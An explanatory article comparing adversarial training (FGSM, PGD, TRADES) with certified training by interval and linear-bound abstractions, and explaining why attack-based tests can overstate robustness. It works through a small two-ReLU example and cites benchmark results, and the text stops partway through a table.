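# Adversarial training and abstraction-based certified training: what each guarantees, and when attack tests overstate robustness

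## What problem do the two kinds of training try to solve?

Adversarial training and certified training both try to make a neural network keep its prediction when its input changes slightly. Their shared objective is to minimise the worst loss that such a change can cause. Nobody can compute that loss exactly for a network of practical size, so each method minimises an estimate instead. Adversarial training uses an estimate that is never too high, while certified training, in its original form, uses one that is never too low. Much of the difference between the resulting networks follows from that choice.

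### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how inputs turn into scores, to make a loss small. The usual loss is cross-entropy. *Certified Training* (2022) writes it in a form that depends only on differences between scores:

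loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y)),

where s_y is the score of the correct class y and the sum runs over all the other classes i. If the correct class leads by a wide margin, every exponential is close to zero and so is the loss. If some other class overtakes it, at least one exponential exceeds 1 and the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. A loss below ln 2 therefore guarantees a correct prediction.

A network with a low average loss on ordinary inputs can still do badly on inputs chosen to fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that efficient procedures can start from an image of one class and find a very similar image that the network puts in a different class. Such an input is called an adversarial example. The network may have classified the original image correctly, and the change can be too small for a person to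 notice.

### Which changes count

Training a network against adversarial examples requires first stating which changes to an input it should withstand. The perturbation region of an input x, written R(x) here, is the set of permitted versions of x, which always includes x itself.

For images, the standard region is a box. Each pixel value may change by at most ε, independently of the others, so R(x) contains every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, common choices are ε = 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The CIFAR-10 choices correspond to two or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Other distance measures give regions of other shapes. For an input with only two values, the box is a square, while a limit on straight-line distance gives a disc.

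A word can't be moved by 0.01, so the region for text has to be defined differently. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give each word of a film review a short list of similar words that may replace it (such as "movies" for "films"). The region contains every combination of these replacements. Although each list is short, the median review in their dataset has 10³¹ permitted versions, and the largest number for any review is 10²⁷¹. The region around an image is also too large to enumerate. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, and with ε = 2/255 each can take up to five whole-number brightness levels, which allows up to 5³⁰⁷² pictures around each original.

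Choosing a region also means judging that everything inside it deserves the same label as the original. This judgement is usually safe for a box with a small ε. For word lists, its safety depends on who drew them up. Jia and colleagues build theirs on substitutions that human judges had found to preserve the label.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small over pairs of an input x and its correct label y. Robust training replaces the loss at x with the highest loss anywhere in the region around x:

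minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in R(x) of loss(θ, x′, y) ].

The quantity in square brackets is the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues, who trace formulations of this type back to Abraham Wald, point out that the two halves of the formula are familiar tasks. The inner maximisation is the attacker's task of finding the permitted input that gives a fixed network the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the trainer's task of changing the weights to reduce that loss.

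This objective is attractive because achieving it would provide a guarantee. If the worst-case loss for an input is below ln 2, the loss is below ln 2 for every version of that input in the region, so the network classifies all of them correctly. An estimate of the worst-case loss does not provide this guarantee if it may be lower than the true maximum.

The true maximum of the loss is hard to find. Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit changes state, the scores are linear functions of the input, and the smallest margin is easy to find. Over a whole region, though, many units switch, and n switching units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The resulting loss surface has many separate peaks, and finding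 one does not reveal whether a higher one exists elsewhere. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that computing the worst-case loss exactly is as hard as exact verification, which is NP-complete.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built an exact verifier and ran it on a small adversarially trained MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. On average, about 546 of them could be either active or inactive within the region. The verifier took an average of 136 seconds per image, even though it stopped at 1,200 seconds and left some images undecided. At that speed, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 94 days on the same machine, and training makes many passes. The weights also change after every small batch, so an answer computed for the old weights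 no longer holds for the new ones.

### A bound from below and a bound from above

What training can afford is an approximation, and there are two natural directions from which to approach the maximum.

An attack searches the region and returns one input from it, x_adv. The loss at x_adv cannot be higher than the maximum loss over the region, but it may be lower, since the search may have stopped at a lower local maximum. Adversarial training minimises the loss at x_adv, which is a lower bound on the maximum.

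An abstraction encloses everything the network could compute on the region in a simpler shape, which usually also contains values that no permitted input produces. The highest loss over this larger set is therefore at least as high as the true worst case. In practice, the abstraction gives a guaranteed minimum for each difference between the correct class's score and another class's score. Cross-entropy rises as these differences shrink, so putting all the minima into the loss formula gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which certified training minimises. This bound can be pessimistic even when each minimum is exact, because the formula treats the minima as occurring at the same input, when they may occur at different ones.

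Together:

loss at x_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the abstraction.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, call the two approaches augmentation and abstraction.

The two bounds support different conclusions. If an attack finds an input that the network gets wrong, the network is not robust there, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If the attack finds no such input, one may still exist. An upper bound below ln 2 from an abstraction proves that no permitted input causes an error, but a high upper bound may be due to a real weakness or only to the extra values inside the enclosing shape.

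Training has the same asymmetry. Adversarial training reduces a lower bound, which repairs the network at the points the attack tried, but the true maximum may stay high elsewhere. Certified training reduces an upper bound, which does limit the true maximum, but part of the effort goes into removing errors that exist only in the abstraction. According to De Palma, adversarially trained networks resist the kinds of attack used in training, but verifiers cannot certify them in reasonable time. De Palma also finds that networks trained purely on abstractions are easy to certify but perform worse on ordinary inputs.

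### Three accuracies and their order

Accuracy over a test set follows the same pattern. Take one test input and ask three yes-or-no questions about it. Does a verifier prove that the network classifies the whole region correctly? Is the network in fact correct on the whole region? Does a given attack fail to find an error there? If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never issues a proof where a counterexample exists, a yes to the proof question implies a yes to the question of fact. And if the network really is correct everywhere in the region, no attack can find an error, because there is none. Counting the yeses over the test set gives

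certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, makes the same point, describing verification as underestimating robustness and attacks as overestimating it. The ordering holds only if all three figures refer to the same network, test inputs and regions. A certified accuracy for ε = 2/255 does not show whether an attack accuracy for ε = 8/255 is too high.

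Suppose there are 100 test inputs, of which a verifier proves 60 robust and 72 survive an attack. The network misclassifies the other 28, either in their original form or after a permitted change. The remaining 12 have neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the true robust accuracy is somewhere from 60 to 72 per cent. Each of the 12 is either a robust input that the verifier was too loose or too slow to prove, or a vulnerable one that the attack missed. The two scores are not enough to determine which, so there is no justification for taking the midpoint. Further testing can narrow the range. If a stronger attack breaks five of the 12 and a longer verification run proves four, the range becomes 64 to 67 per cent, with three inputs unresolved.

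The gap between certified accuracy and attack accuracy can be narrow or very wide. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) retrained a range of methods under common conditions. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, a network trained on a mixture of the two bounds reached 64.41 per cent certified accuracy and 67.69 per cent attack accuracy, leaving 3.28 points undecided. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture had a higher attack accuracy, 72.41 per cent, but the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. For that network, the attack score gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but there is almost no lower bound. It may well be the more robust of the two, but these figures cannot establish that.

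The term "adversarial accuracy" means different things in different papers. Tjeng and colleagues use it for the true share of robust inputs, which their verifier can sometimes determine exactly, while Mao and colleagues use it for a figure they measure with attacks.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following example has a single input x and two ReLUs, so its exact worst case is easy to work out. The clean input is x = 0, the perturbation region is the interval from −1 to 1, and there are two classes. The margin of the correct class is

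m(x) = 1 − 0.5·ReLU(−x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.7),

where w is a weight that takes the value 4, 2 or 1.

At x = 0 both ReLUs are off and the margin is 1. To the left of zero the term ReLU(−x) switches on and the margin falls steadily to 0.5 at x = −1. To the right nothing happens until x = 0.7, where the other unit switches on and the margin starts to fall at rate w, reaching 1 − 0.3w at x = 1. The lowest point must therefore be at one end of the interval, and the exact minimum is the smaller of 0.5 and 1 − 0.3w. With two classes the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), which gives 0.31 at the clean input and the following worst cases:

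| w | Margin at x = −1 | Margin at x = 1 | Exact minimum | Worst-case loss | Robust on the region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.80 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.47 | Yes |

All three versions behave identically up to x = 0.7, including at the clean input. With w = 4, errors occur only above x = 0.95, in one fortieth of the region. An attack that moves left from zero ends at x = −1, where it finds a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Both figures are correct for that point, and the loss is a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss, but the true worst case is 0.80, at x = 1. An abstraction errs in the opposite direction. For w = 2, it may return any guaranteed margin up to 0.4, and if that margin is below zero, it fails to prove that the network is robust, even though it is.

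## How does training on adversarial examples work?

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current network and updating its weights on the examples the attack found. Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. Training computes the same kind of gradient for the weights.

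### The one-step attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The attack requires one gradient calculation.

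The reasoning behind FGSM starts from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. FGSM changes each input by at most ε, but the small changes add up. With n inputs and weights of average size a, they shift the score by ε·a·n. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, ε = 8/255 and weights that average 0.01 in size, the score shifts by almost 1. In a linear two-class model, the attack finds the exact worst case. One such model misclassified 1.6 per cent of MNIST threes and sevens, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised that to 99 per cent. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a single step only approximates the worst case.

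Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on these inputs, giving equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version. This reduced the share of FGSM examples that their type of MNIST network misclassified from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Networks trained instead on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2 per cent. The gain therefore came from searching for damaging inputs, not merely from varying the images. But the test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it gives little information about robustness to stronger attacks.

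### Repeated steps and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues trained on a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps. It begins at a random point x⁰ in the perturbation region R(x) and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any point outside the region to the nearest point inside it. For a box, this means setting each out-of-range pixel to the nearest limit. If a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and a step takes it to 0.54, the projection moves it back to 0.53.

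For each small batch of images, the training loop runs as follows:

1. Hold the weights fixed and move each image to a random point in its region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move each pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the region.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. The last point is x_adv.
5. Compute the loss at x_adv with the original label, and change the weights to reduce it, treating x_adv as a constant.
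6. Discard x_adv and go on to the next batch.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2/255 within ε = 8/255. They drew one random start per image on each pass through the data, since the next pass would supply another. Most of the computation goes into the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

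### The attack on the example network

The two-ReLU network with w = 4 has the margin

m(x) = 1 − 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.7)

on the region from −1 to 1, and its errors all lie above x = 0.95. Where PGD ends up depends entirely on where it starts.

Suppose the attack starts at x = −0.3 with a step size of 0.25. The loss increases as x decreases there, so the attack moves to −0.55, then −0.80, then −1.05, which the projection resets to −1. Further steps leave it at −1. If the attack starts at x = 0.4, it does not move, because both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero. If it starts at x = 0.75, the second ReLU is on and the loss increases with x, so one step reaches the failure at x = 1.

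| Random start | Share of the range | End point | Margin there | Loss there | Gradient of that loss in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 50% | −1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| From 0 to 0.7 | 35% | The start itself | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | 15% | 1 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.165 |

FGSM does worse because it returns the clean input, x = 0, unchanged. It starts from that input, where the gradient is zero if the slope of a ReLU at its corner is defined as zero, as it usually is in software.

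The last column of the table determines what training can repair. The gradient of the loss in w is

∂loss/∂w = ReLU(x − 0.7) / (1 + exp(m)).

At x = −1 the numerator is ReLU(−1.7) = 0, so repeated training on that point leaves w at 4 and the fault at x = 1 remains. If the coefficient 0.5 on the other ReLU is also trainable, training on x = −1 will reduce it. Reducing it to 0.1, for instance, lowers the loss at x = −1 from 0.47 to 0.34. The recorded training loss then falls steadily, while the true worst-case loss is still 0.80.

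Only a start above 0.7 produces a useful update. At x = 1 the gradient is 0.165, so the update lowers w. With a learning rate of 1 (the factor that converts a gradient into a weight change), five of these updates bring w to about 3.2 and make the margin at x = 1 positive. Since 15 per cent of random starts are above 0.7, five useful updates take about 33 passes on average, so fresh random starts do eventually fix this network. With more inputs, useful starts can be far rarer. If a fault appeared only when ten inputs were all above 0.7, and the gradient elsewhere did not lead towards it, a random start would find it about six times in a billion.

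### The robust-optimisation argument

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that real networks mostly do not have faults of this kind. If such faults were everywhere, training on PGD points would achieve little. Their argument has two parts, one about the inner maximisation of the min-max objective and one about the outer minimisation.

To examine the maximisation, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, without extreme outliers. In the example network, by contrast, the attack ends with three quite different losses. When every start leads to roughly the same loss, one start is nearly as good as many. From the similar losses, they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher losses than PGD does, and that a network resistant to PGD would resist all such attacks.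 They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist and that their experiments could not rule these out, since even 100,000 random starts can miss such points.

The second part concerns the weight update. Lowering the loss at x_adv might only move the worst case to another point in the region. Mądry and colleagues addressed this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. Under the theorem's conditions, the gradient of the loss at a point where the loss is highest gives a direction for changing the weights that lowers the maximum loss over the region. This justifies treating x_adv as a constant in step 5.

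The theorem requires a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have, and a true maximiser, which PGD is not guaranteed to find. In the example network, the theorem does not apply once the attack has stopped at x = −1. Mądry and colleagues conceded that the conditions do not hold and relied on experiments instead. The loss on attacked training images fell consistently in their runs, which is encouraging, but that loss was only PGD's lower bound on the worst-case loss.

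Network size also mattered. Small MNIST networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Larger networks reached a lower loss on the attacked images. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε fitted those one-step examples but had no resistance to PGD, a failure related to what later work calls catastrophic overfitting.

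The best CIFAR-10 network in the study had a natural accuracy of 87.3 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under seven-step PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty-step PGD.

### TRADES

Standard adversarial training uses only the attacked image, so it has no setting for how much natural accuracy to give up in exchange for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, supplied one with a method called TRADES. They began by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs with an error somewhere in their region, into two parts:

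robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong before any change. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary, where the prediction switches, that a permitted change can take them across. In training, each part has its own term:

loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in R(x) of loss(f(x), f(x′)).

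f(x) is the network's output on x. The first term trains the network to classify clean images correctly. The second compares the outputs on x′ and x, which trains the network to keep its prediction the same across the region, whether or not that prediction is correct. Increasing 1/λ gives the second term more weight. Because the second term does not use the label, training can also apply it to unlabelled images.

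TRADES searches for x′ using PGD, starting from x plus a little random noise. The noise is needed because the two outputs are identical at x′ = x, so the difference between them is at its minimum, the gradient is zero, and PGD would never move from that point.

On a fairly small CIFAR-10 network, raising the TRADES robustness weight, 1/λ, from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5 to 50.6 per cent and reduced natural accuracy from 91.3 to 81.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network with 1/λ = 6, which scored 56.61 per cent under twenty-step PGD at ε = 0.031, just below 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' earlier network scored 47.04 per cent in the same test. Extending the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the larger TRADES network's accuracy only to 56.43 per cent.

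Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far the robust error can exceed the lowest achievable natural error. The bound uses the exact maximum over the region, but the training algorithm uses the value PGD finds, which may be too low. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to the trained network.

### What the method delivers

Adversarial training requires little of the network or the region, only a way to search the region for inputs with high loss and a way to train on the inputs found. PGD works for any network with usable gradients and any region with a practical projection. If the region consists of word substitutions, the search can try replacement words instead of following a gradient. The same loop works for networks with very different designs and for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters.

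Adversarial training gives high measured resistance to attack, but no proof of robustness. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the network trained by Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2 per cent under 40 steps of PGD from one random start. The same network scored 89.3 per cent under 100 steps from 20 starts, because the second attack found more of its errors.

Accuracies under attack are therefore comparable only when the attack is the same. The usual reference for CIFAR-10 is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the leaderboard's 98 entries for ε = 8/255 and found a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 53.44 per cent. The highest-scoring network reached 75.28 per cent and had a natural accuracy of 93.6 per cent.

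That record comes from a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, a WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers deep, with each layer 16 times the standard width). It has more than the 316 million parameters they report for a shallower network of the same width. They kept PGD and TRADES but scaled up the training. The attack takes ten steps, the loss is the TRADES loss with 1/λ = 5, and most of the training images come from generative models, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Training used 500 million samples, drawing on 300 million distinct synthetic images, and took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network reached 73.71 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack.

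*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the figure to 75.28 per cent without retraining. It inserts an operation before each activation function that replaces values close to their average with the average itself, so that small variations do not pass through. Amini and colleagues add the operation after training because no gradient passes back through it for those values. A gradient attack therefore gets no gradient there either, much as it gets none between 0 and 0.7 in the example network. Some of the extra 1.57 points may come from adversarial examples being harder to find, rather than from the network making fewer errors.

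Wu, Song and colleagues come close without such an operation. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, they report 74.97 per cent for a large vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They too combined ten-step TRADES with synthetic images.

| Source | Network | Extra training data | Natural accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attack |
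|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet | None | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step PGD |
| Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 56.61% | 20-step PGD |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | Synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack |
| Amini and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 with added operation | As for Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |

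The scores in the first two rows would be somewhat lower under AutoAttack, which is the stronger test. Much of the rise comes from scale. A small network trained with ten-step PGD still scores only 46.95 per cent under AutoAttack in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

Robustness also reduces natural accuracy, which is accuracy on unchanged images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, the leaderboard networks' natural accuracy was 7.59 points lower.

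Further scaling looks unpromising. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predict that AutoAttack accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what their record network needed. Part of the shortfall may come from attacks that change what the image shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that this network got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 of them no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class. Excluding those raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. The panel was small and not independent, but its judgements cast doubt on the assumption that every image within 8/255 of the original deserves the original label.

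## How does training on abstractions work?

Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that covers the whole perturbation region, so it doesn't depend on a starting point or stop at a local maximum. The calculation produces a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, and training changes the weights to raise that bound. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on sets of possible values instead of single values to prove facts about every run.

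### Sets in place of numbers

A neural network is a program made of a few kinds of steps, mostly weighted sums and ReLUs. Abstract interpretation gives each step a counterpart that works on shapes. If the input shape contains every value that could reach the step, the output shape must contain every value that could leave it. When all the counterparts meet this condition, the final shape contains every output the network can produce for inputs in the region. The exact set of values soon becomes too complicated to describe, so each counterpart encloses it in a simpler shape that includes extra values.

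The simplest shape is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each value but doesn't capture how the values vary together. Passing boxes through a network is called interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes as a form of abstract interpretation. Mirman and colleagues were the first to train a certifiably robust network with interval bounds, in 2018, according to *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues then made the method much more effective in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

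### From an input interval to a loss

It is convenient to describe a box by its centre c and its radius r, which is half its width in each direction. For an image x with the usual perturbation region, the centre is x and every radius is ε. An affine layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, turns this box into one with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre passes through the layer like any other input. The radius comes from the same worst case that FGSM finds on a linear model, with each input contributing the size of its weight times its own radius. The limits for each output of a single affine layer are therefore exact.

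A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval from l to u, which gives the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). If l is positive, the interval does not change. If u is negative, the interval shrinks to the single value 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, meaning that it may be on or off within the region, and the new interval runs from 0 to u.

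To find a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus another class's score, Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last layer's weights and then compute the interval of the difference. This can give a tighter bound than subtracting the other class's highest score from the correct class's lowest. For example, suppose a hidden value h lies between 0 and 1, the correct score is 2h and the other score is 1.5h. Bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, but the true difference is 0.5h, which is never negative. Training minimises the upper bound on the loss obtained by putting these lower bounds into the cross-entropy formula.

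IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues found that each pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps.

### The calculation on the example network

The example network has the margin m(x) = 1 − 0.5·ReLU(−x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.7) on the region from −1 to 1. The input to its left-hand ReLU, −x, lies between −1 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The input to the other, x − 0.7, lies between −1.7 and 0.3, so the output lies between 0 and 0.3. Both outputs reduce the margin, which is therefore at least

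1 − 0.5 × 1 − w × 0.3 = 0.5 − 0.3w.

| w | Exact minimum margin | Minimum from IBP | Worst-case loss | Loss from IBP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.80 | 1.10 | No proof, and the network does make errors |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.51 | 0.74 | No proof, although the network is robust |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.60 | Proof |

The middle row is a false alarm. IBP combines the left-hand ReLU's highest output, which occurs at x = −1, with the right-hand ReLU's highest output, which occurs at x = 1. No single input produces both, but the two intervals don't show which outputs can occur together.

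Each update on the IBP loss lowers w, whereas 85 per cent of PGD's random starts left it unchanged. The gradient of the IBP loss in w is 0.3/(1 + exp(m̲)), where m̲ = 0.5 − 0.3w. It is positive for every w and equals 0.200 at w = 4. With a learning rate of 1, four updates bring w to about 3.2, and the network then makes no errors on the region. IBP can prove this only after ten more updates, when w ≈ 1.55. Those ten updates correct no errors but widen the margin at x = 1.

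If the coefficient 0.5 is also trainable, its gradient at w = 4 is 0.668, more than three times the gradient for w. Training then changes the left-hand side most, even though the network never made an error there, because lowering either term raises the IBP minimum. In a large network, training changes many harmless weights in this way, which reduces what the network can represent.

### Word substitutions as intervals

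The same formulas work for text because a text network first replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers it has learned for that word. Suppose the vectors have two entries, "films" is (0.2, 0.7), and its permitted replacements are "movies" at (0.3, 0.5) and "pictures" at (0.6, 0.6). The smallest box containing all three runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first entry and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second. Jia and colleagues train with IBP on such boxes, one for each word in the review.

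A review of 200 words then needs 200 boxes, however many combinations the word lists allow. Every combination picks one point from each box, so bounds that hold for all the boxes together hold for all 10³¹ versions of a typical review. The region for an image is already a box, but the boxes for text contain extra points even before the first layer. In the example, the point (0.2, 0.5) belongs to no word, yet the proof still requires the network to classify it correctly. One unusual replacement with a distant vector widens the box for the whole list. Training can also adjust the word vectors to bring permitted replacements closer together, which shrinks the boxes.

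### Schedules, initialisation and dead units

An untrained network gives IBP such wide intervals that training on the full region from the start tends to fail. Gowal and colleagues therefore introduce the certified loss gradually. Their training loss is

κ · (loss on the clean input) + (1 − κ) · (loss from IBP).

During training, the weight κ falls from 1 to 1/2 while ε rises slowly from 0 to its target. At ε = 0 the box is a single point and the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss, so training starts with a familiar problem and each increase in ε makes it only slightly harder. The team's ablation tests, which remove one ingredient at a time, showed that the ε schedule was necessary. The final ε can also exceed the value used in testing. The best MNIST network for ε = 0.3 was trained with ε = 0.4, and its certified accuracy was 91.95 per cent, compared with 80.68 per cent for the best earlier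 single network. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 21.78 to 32.04 per cent.

Shi and colleagues investigated why the gradual start was needed. In a freshly initialised network, they calculate, each layer multiplies the average interval width by

(n/2) · (average absolute weight),

where n is the number of inputs to each unit and the factor 1/2 comes from the ReLU. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard choice for ordinary training, this multiplier is √n/4. For a layer with 32,768 inputs per unit it is about 45, and the multipliers of successive layers compound. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the multiplier exactly 1.

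They also found that IBP training switches off too many ReLUs. A unit that stays off throughout the region outputs exactly 0, an interval of no width, so turning units off is an easy way to tighten the bounds, but it also blocks gradients and leaves the network with fewer working units. To counter this, they added batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales a layer's values, after every affine layer. While ε was rising, they also penalised interval growth and an imbalance between active and inactive units. With these changes, a CIFAR-10 network reached 34.97 per cent certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 after 160 passes through the data. An earlier method had used 2,000 passes, 900 of them for the gradual start.

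### Tighter shapes and their cost

The main weakness of boxes is that they don't record how values depend on each other. For example, two values that can each vary by 1 together fill a square. If one layer rotates the square by 45 degrees and the next rotates it back, the two layers together change nothing. But IBP encloses the tilted square in an upright box 1.41 times as wide, and the second rotation widens the box by the same factor, so the final box is twice as wide as the original square. After five such pairs, it is 32 times as wide.

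A zonotope avoids this by writing each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, for example 3 + 0.5e₁ − 0.2e₂, where e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1. Affine layers only change the multiples, so opposite effects cancel as they should, and the square returns to its original size. Precision is lost only at unstable ReLUs. DeepZ, a zonotope method, encloses an unstable ReLU with input v between l and u in a slanted band:

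λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ λ(v − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

DeepPoly and CROWN, which two groups developed separately and which are mathematically identical, give every value a lower and an upper linear function of the layer before. They use the same upper line as DeepZ. Their lower line is 0 if the interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, and v otherwise. To bound an output, they substitute these lines backwards through the network until only the original input remains. For the example network, the upper lines for its two ReLUs are 0.5 − 0.5x and 0.15 + 0.15x, which gives

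m(x) ≥ 0.75 − 0.15w + (0.25 − 0.15w)x.

The right-hand side is lowest at one end of the region. Its minimum is −0.2 for w = 4, 0.4 for w = 2 and 0.5 for w = 1. These are the exact lowest margins, so the false alarm disappears. The bound is exact here because the lines meet the ReLUs at the two ends of the region, where the example's lowest margins happen to be. In deeper networks, the bound loses some precision at every unstable unit.

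Some hybrids need less computation. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, describe hBox, which treats affine layers exactly but gives each unstable ReLU a plain interval. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for all the intermediate bounds and linear bounds only for the final output. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* that this reduces the computation from quadratic to linear in the number of layers.

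The extra precision takes more time and memory. On the small MNIST network where IBP took 3.5 seconds per pass, Gowal and colleagues needed two minutes with CAP, a method by Wong and Kolter that computes the same bounds as DeepZ, even with an approximation to speed it up. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a standard implementation of CROWN needs substantially more memory than IBP. Even tighter shapes, such as the polynomial bounds listed in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), require more computation.

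### Why the loosest abstraction usually trains best

One would expect the extra computation to produce better networks. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with each abstraction and certified each network with the abstraction used to train it. Their tightness score measures how many inputs each abstraction can certify on one ordinarily trained MNIST network over a range of ε. A higher score means a tighter abstraction.

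| Abstraction | Tightness score | Certified accuracy, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Continuous loss? | Low sensitivity? |
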